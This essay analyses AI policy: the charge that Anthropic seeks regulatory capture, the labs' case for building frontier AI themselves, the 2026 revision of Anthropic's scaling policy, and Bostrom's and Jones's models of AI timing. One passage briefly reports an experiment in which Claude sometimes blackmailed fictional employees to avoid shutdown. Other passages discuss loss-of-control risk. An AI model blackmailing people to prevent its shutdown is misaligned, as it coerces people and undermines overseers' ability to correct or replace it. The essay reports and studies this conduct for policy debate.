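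The argument is that frightened legislators write strict rules, which require lawyers, testers and paperwork. A large company can easily pay for these and a small one can't, so the large company ends up with fewer rivals. Clark could be sincerely afraid and still favour rules that suit his employer.

Sacks has repeated and extended the charge since then:

- On 11 June 2026 he reposted his original words and told readers to "look how many people are saying it", as Newcomer and Dotan (2026) reported in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*. The number of people who repeat an accusation is poor evidence that it is true.
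- In July he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open-source models, whose developers let anyone download and modify them. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives his example of two American start-ups that built on a Chinese open model, Kimi K2.5.
- In August he said that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would hold the country back against China.

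Anthropic's first replies were conciliatory. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei issued a statement listing points of agreement, including a preference for one national AI standard. He quoted Vice President JD Vance's view that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and wrote, "That perfectly captures our view", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reported. Supporting a national standard partly answers the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but agreeing with Vance does not address whether regulation would hurt Anthropic's competitors.

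### Who would pay for the rules Anthropic wants

Readers can test the charge of regulatory capture against the rules Anthropic supports, whatever its motives are. Amodei made this argument in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt smaller firms or less capable models.

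Amodei lists three state laws that Anthropic supported, SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes them as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety policy and published risk reports, so it probably had to change less than a less open competitor would. Supporting the laws therefore gives Anthropic some advantage, but it is also what one would expect from a company that thought these practices were good and wanted everyone to adopt them.

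Its June 2026 proposal is a better test because it is much stricter. Independent evaluators would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. According to Newcomer and Dotan, the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

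The computing threshold alone would not protect start-ups very well, because a thousand chips that each perform a million billion operations a second would reach it in less than four months. The financial thresholds provide most of the protection, since a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt from the rules however large its model was.

Medium-sized companies would be worse off. If compliance cost an illustrative $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but less than 0.1% for Anthropic, whose annualized sales Kahn reported in August as $65 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue in July, would also be covered once it spent enough on research. So Sacks is wrong if he means that the proposal would crush small start-ups, but he has a point about the companies most likely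 to catch up with Anthropic.

Anthropic would still take on a serious risk itself. It has more frontier models to submit for testing than a newcomer, and a blocked release could cost it far more than the testing. Government interference is a real possibility, because in June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

Exemptions for small companies also don't fully answer Sacks's complaint about open models. An exempt start-up can still suffer if the large company whose free model it uses can no longer release one. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but the effect would depend on what evaluators demanded of a model that nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

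Sacks's accusation leaves out the policy that suits Anthropic best, the tighter controls Amodei wants on selling advanced chips to China. These would hold back Chinese competitors, including the makers of cheap open models, at little direct cost to Anthropic. Amodei argues that autocracies must not lead in AI, which may be a good reason for the controls. Because a rule can help both one company and the public, its effect on competition can't settle whether it is regulatory capture.

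Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, drew the opposite complaint. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed the bill, which the governor vetoed, and later endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53. "Opposed" is too strong, because Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047, and in the second, written after the bill was amended, he judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He says he had mixed feelings because rules written too early might miss the real dangers.

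The history Lansing describes still counts against Sacks's view, because a company using fear to get the harshest possible rules should have welcomed SB 1047 from the start. Lansing suspects that Anthropic prefers rules it can comfortably live with, which fits the events of 2024 and 2025 better. That explanation fits the June proposal less well, since few companies would be comfortable with a regulator that could block the sale of their main product.

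### Warnings as advertising

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It did not name President Trump. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), interpreted the filing as a warning that the company might remain a target of his administration, and as a sign that it had no plans to change its behaviour.

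This counts somewhat against the idea that talking about danger is free publicity. The State of AI argues that for five years the subject had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because it set the company apart from OpenAI. A prospectus is different because a company can be liable for what it tells prospective investors, though that liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, however unlikely. The backlash warning is more credible than most because Sacks had been publicly attacking the company for a year. But investors can't learn from it whether the safety positions cost Anthropic more than they bring in.

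Newcomer and Dotan think Anthropic's support for regulation helps it recruit and keep the best AI researchers, who matter more than almost anything else to its success. They also describe a view, increasingly popular in Silicon Valley, that Anthropic's warnings about AI are "the best marketing money can buy", because every company wants a model powerful enough to threaten global security.

If that is right, customers learn that the product is extraordinarily capable whether they read that AI could cure most diseases or that it could help build a biological weapon. This would explain why one company publishes both hopeful and frightening essays, without relying on Amodei's beliefs about hope and fear.

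Newcomer and Dotan reject the cynical explanation and conclude that Anthropic's message is good marketing because it is sincere. They point out that the company grew out of concerns about safety and that its people had worried about the release of ChatGPT. A sincere message can still benefit the company commercially, and that benefit doesn't show that the warnings are false.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on motives

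Outsiders can check the timing of a company's publications. Quartz called the timing of "The Adolescence of Technology" "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. One coincidence proves little about a company that updates its products so often. A fair test would measure whether many warnings coincide with major launches and funding rounds more often than expected by chance.

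Fortune reported on 6 June 2026 that Altman and Amodei had both withdrawn their predictions of mass job losses as they prepared to sell shares. Within days, Amodei published "Policy on the AI Exponential", which warns of lasting job losses. If he had toned down his warnings to please investors, he would probably have kept quiet about jobs until after the sale.

A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its power. A warning that it often ignores instructions is much worse for sales, because customers want to give it work and let it work unsupervised. If warnings were mainly advertising, Anthropic would publish many of the first kind and few of the second. Amodei gives an example of the second kind in his September essay, where he writes that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic. Counting both kinds across all of the company's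 reports would be more informative than any one admission.

One could test for regulatory capture by looking at the amendments Anthropic requests when legislators draft a bill. Requests that reduce its own costs but not its rivals' would support Sacks's claim, as would a campaign to remove the exemptions for smaller companies. If Anthropic still supported a regulator's power to block models after the regulator had blocked one of its own, that would be strong evidence against his claim.

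Sacks himself proposed a test in September 2026, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, and to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" or for a government approval process, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A company that accepts a burden without demanding that its competitors share it gives better evidence of concern than one that only asks for laws.

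Anthropic has done this on a small scale by promising outside evaluators access much like an employee's, whether or not other labs do the same. Refusing to slow down unless other labs do too is harder to interpret, because a company that cared only about profit would refuse, but so would one that sincerely believed less careful rivals would overtake it.

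## How do the labs argue from AI's benefits to building it themselves?

A forecast that AI will cure diseases does not by itself give any particular company a reason to build it. Safety-focused labs fill the gap with the participation argument, which holds that a careful lab should build frontier AI because others will build it anyway and its presence makes the outcome better. Anthropic has made this case most fully, but in pieces, in documents published between March 2023 and November 2026. Put together, the argument has five premises:

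1. Powerful AI will bring very large benefits. (*Benefits*)
2. Other developers will build it whether or not this lab does. (*Competition*)
3. How dangerous it is depends on how people build it. (*Risk*)
4. A careful lab at the frontier lowers the total risk, including the risk from other labs' models. (*Risk*)
5. A lab can stay at the frontier only if it succeeds commercially. (*Competition*)

Therefore, a careful lab should build frontier AI and sell it.

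Only one premise concerns benefits, and the conclusion would follow without it. Suppose rivals were certain to build dangerous machines with no benefits, and a careful builder could make all the machines less dangerous by building one too. The careful builder would still have a reason to do so.

Amodei nevertheless gives the benefits a prominent place. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. But people lose the benefits only if nobody builds AI, and the participation argument assumes that somebody will. The benefits are therefore a reason against a worldwide halt, but much less clearly a reason for Anthropic to build AI.

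### From danger to benefits

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued almost entirely from danger. Anthropic thought rapid progress would probably continue, because more computing power made models predictably better and developers were using far more of it each year. The company might have preferred a transition that took centuries, but it thought it had to prepare for the faster one it expected.

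Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers needed frontier models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to learn how those methods change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

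These reasons support working near the frontier, but not leading it. At first, Anthropic acted accordingly. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude once the gap with public models had narrowed. By November 2026, Amodei was arguing that a careful lab influences its rivals most when it is ahead of them, though he conceded that being ahead also speeds up the field.

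In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak found it unpersuasive because it didn't discuss incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and he wanted to know why they would resist. He also asked why other labs would take any notice of safety work Anthropic published. Amodei has since offered an answer to the second question, but it relies on commercial success, which makes the incentive problem worse.

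Benefits are more prominent in Anthropic's later documents. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the character and values that Anthropic tries to train into its model. They call building a potentially dangerous technology "a calculated bet" that makes sense "if powerful AI is coming regardless". They also write that many copies of Claude working autonomously might compress decades of science into a few years and help lift billions out of poverty. Failing to help therefore usually has a downside, so they conclude that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Anthropic thus uses its vision of AI's benefits to shape how Claude behaves as well as to explain why the company exists.

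Askell and colleagues also state the premise about money, describing commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling anything, which shows that a lab can do without revenue for a while. But it has not shown that it can keep up with the leading labs that way, and a lab with no customers has less influence over industry norms.

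### Does risk depend on the builder?

In his November essay, Amodei argues that developers can change the odds of an AI disaster, and that people are wrong to think of building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of one. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well the developer tests them. People are more or less likely to lose control of a model depending on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing internally, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong.

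In 2023, Anthropic described a case in which this would be false. In its "pessimistic scenario", nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. A careful lab would then have to gather evidence of the danger and warn others. Anthropic cautioned that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI existed. A lab could therefore follow the participation argument in good faith, see encouraging results for years, and discover too late that being careful had not made its AI safe.

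Amodei answers part of this worry in "The Adolescence of Technology". He rejects the theory that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because he has often seen tidy theories about AI fail. He thinks models pick up many humanlike motives from their training data instead of pursuing a single goal. This is a reasonable objection to people who are certain of doom, but if AI is as unpredictable as he says, nobody can be very confident that careful training will work either. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so it matters what evidence would convince it.

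### The race to the top

Anthropic's "race to the top" argument is that a careful and successful lab leads its competitors to copy its safety practices. The lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition then pushes other companies to adopt it. Amodei says the term doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. Many of Anthropic's hires chose it because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

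This is plausible because frontier labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Recruitment could also have the opposite effect, because a researcher who turns down a rival over its safety record won't be there to argue for safety.

Amodei says customers sometimes exert similar pressure. Business customers might well demand a model that follows instructions reliably, because they suffer when it doesn't. They have less reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit strangers, as many safeguards against catastrophe do. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei writes that they account for close to 5%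 of the cost of running some models. Some competitors have added classifiers too, but others haven't, and he worries that companies will remove them to save money. He admits that no single company can solve this problem.

Published methods can spread more easily because rivals don't have to invent them. Amodei gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, and says other companies have adopted parts of it. Such methods can also improve a product, so a rival may copy them even if it cares little about preventing catastrophe.

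Anthropic also tries to change what the public expects. With each model, it publishes a "system card", often hundreds of pages long, that describes the model's abilities and risks. It also publicised an experiment in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. It found that other companies' models often did the same. Journalists and legislators can use disclosures like this to ask every developer specific questions.

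A recent case is Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators in. In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with them and that a White House accord on superintelligence had called for similar steps across the industry. If competitors now let evaluators in, that would be good evidence for the race to the top, although government pressure would be part of the reason.

In January Amodei wrote that the worst companies can endanger everybody even if the best have excellent practices. He thought commercial pressure would make it increasingly hard to focus on loss of control, and that the only solution was legislation.

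### Did other labs copy Anthropic's safety framework?

The best test of the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. It was the first written framework from a frontier developer for managing catastrophic risks. Its if-then commitments required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and activated the third, ASL-3, for some models in May 2025.

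Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI did so in December 2023, but DeepMind took until May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments they would write such frameworks.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has tracked which companies publish safety frameworks. Its 2024 comparison covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed nine more companies: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Four more companies had joined the Seoul pledge by then, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of those had published a framework. METR's December 2025 update listed the same twelve.

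The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but there are other explanations. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he and METR developed the basic idea and pitched it in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, so OpenAI and DeepMind could have taken it from METR. The nine later companies published after the Seoul pledge, which gave them a reason to act regardless of what Anthropic did. More recently, laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require similar documents.

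Anthropic probably had more influence on what the frameworks contained than on whether they existed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and that the frameworks became a foundation for the new laws. Anthropic also showed that a developer could adopt such a policy and still do well commercially, which METR could not have shown. Nobody knows whether, without Anthropic, OpenAI would have written its framework a year later or not at all.

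A company can also have a safety framework without being careful. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. Competition seems to have done much more to get companies to publish safety policies than to get them to adopt strict rules.

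### What Anthropic removed in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the original's best-known commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The table draws on Williams and Freund.

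| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic would pause development and release, with an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Theft of models by hostile states | Anthropic planned to require much stronger security for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | Anthropic would have to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | A recommendation for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
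| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | A system card for each model | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals |

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem, in which each party does badly by acting alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

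Anthropic gave three further reasons in February. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial was still inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, some planned safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research institute RAND had judged its highest level of security "currently not possible". The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

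Karnofsky, who led the revision, thinks the old rules had also begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models fell short, though he doesn't believe anyone made an unreasonable decision. This is one of the better arguments for the change, because a rule that discourages people from noticing danger can be worse than no rule. His account also shows how strongly commercial pressure affected even a lab founded to resist it.

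Critics regard the change as a broken promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such commitments by labs worthless.

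Anthropic's written commitments changed less than the headlines suggested. The 2023 policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause was likely. They first reacted negatively, but came to prefer honesty about this to a commitment Anthropic would not keep.

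The change in the starting point may matter more. Previously, Anthropic began with strict standards for future models and could lower them if its competitors didn't follow. Now it begins with looser standards and will adopt the strictest ones only if other companies do so too or if it has a clear lead. A lab that waits for its rivals to adopt strict standards isn't leading them to do so. Anthropic has promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost is similar, so a rival could at least lead Anthropic to improve. But companies can also copy weaker rules, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use the revision as an excuse to loosen theirs.

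The revision also exposes a problem with the participation argument. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer, any precaution that would make it fall behind seems to make the world more dangerous. So the argument for building AI can also justify abandoning a commitment to stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI couldn't be safe, but Karnofsky expects a long period in which nobody can show convincingly that the risks are low or high. Anthropic would probably keep building AI during that period.

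Under its current policy, Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports whether it believes a model's benefits to the world justify the risks of training or releasing it. Under the old policy, it promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. An optimistic estimate of what AI can do for medicine could now help to justify releasing a model that remains dangerous. Anthropic makes that estimate itself, and an independent reviewer has to check its reasoning only in certain circumstances.

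### Must democracies build powerful AI first?

In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei argues that democracies have to develop powerful AI before authoritarian states do, a reason for building it that is unrelated to cures.

In the essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. He discusses five dangers: AI that pursues its own aims, individuals who use it for mass destruction, states or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. He thinks the odds of overcoming them are good if people act decisively. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, considered the remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

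Dictators depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei argues that AI could remove that limit by running swarms of armed drones, reading everyone's messages and producing propaganda for each citizen. He thinks that only a country with comparable AI could defend itself. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, an early lead could become permanent. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, since China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

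He concludes that democracies can't just stop building powerful AI. If one company doesn't build it, he writes, others will "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going". He favours export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, which he argues would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

This plan leaves more room to slow down than Amodei allowed in January. He wrote then that stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" and that he could see a way only to "a slight moderation". But he also wrote that China was several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity. If that is right and the export controls hold, democracies could slow down by a year or two and still be ahead. He later said that this much extra time could greatly reduce the risk. Fear of China is therefore a reason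 for democracies not to stop indefinitely, but it doesn't show that they need to go as fast as they can.

Amodei is also very sure that China can't be persuaded. He sees no way to enforce an agreement on a technology with so much economic and military value. Yet he thinks governments might cooperate against biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". China's leaders would presumably not want to lose control of their own AI either. The comparison is imperfect, because a government might hope to gain a lot from AI if it avoided disaster, whereas nobody benefits from a plague. A reader of Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* asked what evidence would lead China to stop and how Amodei could find it. Amodei has since become somewhat more hopeful. His September plan includes trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and in November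 he welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

A hostile state doesn't need to build a frontier model if it can steal one. Anthropic now treats security that would protect against theft by states only as a recommendation to the industry. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for the company to reach that level of security within about two years without pausing or doing something similarly drastic. A democratic lab that builds the most capable model before it can protect that model may therefore speed up the outcome it is trying to prevent.

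Amodei recognises that a victory for democracies would not be enough for safety either. He lists democracies as a source of danger, because a government could use AI against its own citizens with the help of very few people. He also lists AI companies, including his own. The race to the top has not visibly reached the Chinese developers he fears most, since none of the twelve companies on METR's list is from China.

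### DeepMind began with the benefits

DeepMind's case for building AI relies much more on what AI could do than on the need to keep up with other developers. When its founders pitched the company to investors in 2010, few others were seriously trying to build general AI, so the founders could hardly argue that they had to join a race.

DeepMind also has less need to claim that commercial success serves safety, because Google's other businesses can pay for its research. Hassabis shares Amodei's worry about competition between labs, but his main reason for DeepMind to exist is the promise of scientific discovery. This leaves DeepMind more exposed than Anthropic to the objection that science might get many of the same benefits from narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures.

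The participation argument became stronger as more labs acted on it. Distrust of Google helped produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's leaders helped produce Anthropic. Each group of founders had serious reasons for its distrust, but each also added a capable competitor, which gave the next group more reason to say that others would build AI anyway.

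## Do AI's benefits count in favour of one lab's decision to build it?

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei wrote that many of AI's benefits seemed "inevitable", and in "The Adolescence of Technology" he called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Suppose he is right, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease will arrive in 2036 whether or not Anthropic exists. People might admire Anthropic if it found the cure, but patients would have had it in the same year anyway.

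The counterfactual impact of a lab's decision to build AI is the difference between what happens if it builds AI and what would happen if it didn't. AI's benefits could be enormous even if one lab's counterfactual impact on them is close to zero. Amodei says he talks mostly about risks because many of the benefits will come anyway. That reasoning applies equally to the decision to build AI, though he doesn't apply it there.

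### The value of joining

A simple model helps separate what a lab changes from what would happen anyway. Suppose powerful AI leads either to a good outcome or to a catastrophe, and a lab is deciding whether to join those building the most advanced AI.

- p₁ is the chance of a good outcome if the lab joins, and p₀ is the chance if it stays out.
- B is the value of the good outcome, and C is the cost of a catastrophe.
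- d is the number of years by which joining brings powerful AI forward.
- v is the value people lose for each year that the good outcome is delayed.

If the lab stays out, the expected value is p₀B − (1 − p₀)C. If it joins, the good outcome comes d years sooner and is worth B + vd, so the expected value is p₁(B + vd) − (1 − p₁)C. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

**Value of joining = (p₁ − p₀)(B + C) + p₁vd**

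The first term is the change in risk multiplied by everything at stake. The second is the value of getting the benefits sooner, if they come at all. Because B never appears on its own, a better future makes each percentage point of risk matter more without making joining more attractive in itself. It therefore favours a lab that reduces the risk and counts against one that increases it.

To compare the terms using invented numbers, suppose B + C is 100 and v is 1, so that each year of delay loses 1% of what is at stake. If joining brings AI forward by half a year and p₁ is 0.9, the gain from timing is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each percentage point of added catastrophe risk loses 1 on this scale, so the lab cancels the whole gain if it makes a catastrophe 0.45 percentage points more likely. If v is 2.5, the break-even increase in risk is about 1.1 percentage points.

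The table shows the value of joining for other values of d, with v = 1 and p₁ = 0.9.

| Effect on when AI arrives | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk stays the same | Risk rises by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year later | +0.55 | −0.45 | −1.45 |
| No change | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Five weeks sooner | +1.09 | +0.09 | −0.91 |
| Half a year sooner | +1.45 | +0.45 | −0.55 |
| Two years sooner | +2.80 | +1.80 | +0.80 |

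A lab that brought AI forward by two years could make it somewhat more dangerous and still do good overall. But a lab can't easily claim to speed AI up that much if it also claims, as Amodei does, that others would build it "nearly as fast". If its rivals are a few months behind, the change in risk matters much more than the change in timing. A lab that slowed the field down could also do good overall if it made AI safe enough to compensate.

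The formula slightly overstates the case for joining because it leaves out the ordinary years people would lose if a lab, by bringing AI forward, also brought forward a catastrophe. The result also depends heavily on v, the term that visions of cured diseases influence most.

### How much does a year of delay cost?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two very different answers, depending on which people he counted. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about ten trillion stars, and he assumed that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that humanity delayed settling it.

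Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument sounds like a case for going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people could realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he calculated that reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. In the formula, v would be less than 0.0000001, so getting AI half a year sooner would justify an added risk of less than one in two billion.

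This result assumes that future lives matter as much as present ones and that creating more happy people makes the world better. Some philosophers reject the second assumption. A person-affecting view judges an action by how it affects people who already exist or will exist anyway, so no one loses anything if a possible person is never born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who holds this view should care more about speed, because people alive now can enjoy the new technology only if they live to see it.

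Bostrom developed this second answer more than twenty years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. It also assumes that, if superintelligence went well, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once is then better than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. On these assumptions, any risk below 97% is worth accepting. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

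Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The comparison fits a choice between building it now and never having it, but a lab with capable rivals doesn't face that choice. If the lab stays out, its rivals will still build superintelligence, perhaps a few months later.

His assumptions imply a much lower limit for one lab. If people have 40 years left on average and the same share of them dies each year, one in 40 dies during a year of delay. v is then about 2.5, the higher figure in the example, so half a year is worth about 1.1 percentage points of extra risk.

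Even this is probably too high. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. His model has more than three times as many deaths in the near future because it ignores age. Most people alive today are young enough to live for decades, so relatively few would die during a six-month delay. With the actual death rate, v is about 0.75 and the break-even point is about a third of a percentage point.

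All these figures also depend on the medicine arriving six months sooner if AI does. If regulators become overloaded, as Amodei now fears, some drugs could spend those six months waiting for approval.

### When is it worth waiting for safer AI?

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. In his model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in the risk of catastrophe outweighs the ordinary deaths during that year. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, for example, launching immediately is best only when the risk is below about 19%. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

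| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when the risk is high and safety progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it not worthwhile. The best wait also depends on how much people value the distant future. If they discount each later year of life by 3%, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

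These waiting times still apply to a choice for the whole world. They are relevant to Amodei's view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right and the risk is 20%, a delay of that length would be worthwhile even for people who care only about those alive today.

Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". But Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy, and he left the interests of future generations for later work.

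*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive now. This was the main complaint when Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong. One commenter argued that the assumption almost determines the answer, because if AI can make the present generation immortal and nothing else counts, nearly any gamble is worth taking. Others pointed out that people alive now want their children to be happy and humanity to survive, so a calculation of their remaining years leaves out much of what they care about. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He added that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

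Another commenter objected that Bostrom paid too little attention to other ways of extending life. If ordinary medicine or narrow AI could slow ageing, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees, and says in the paper that if we learned age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for much safer AI might make sense.

### Cures matter more than wealth

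Bostrom's models leave out money. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. Its results depend on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however rich people become.

In Jones's first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption, and more as they get richer. How long society should use the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance that everyone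 dies. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% risk. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, society should not use the AI at all for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

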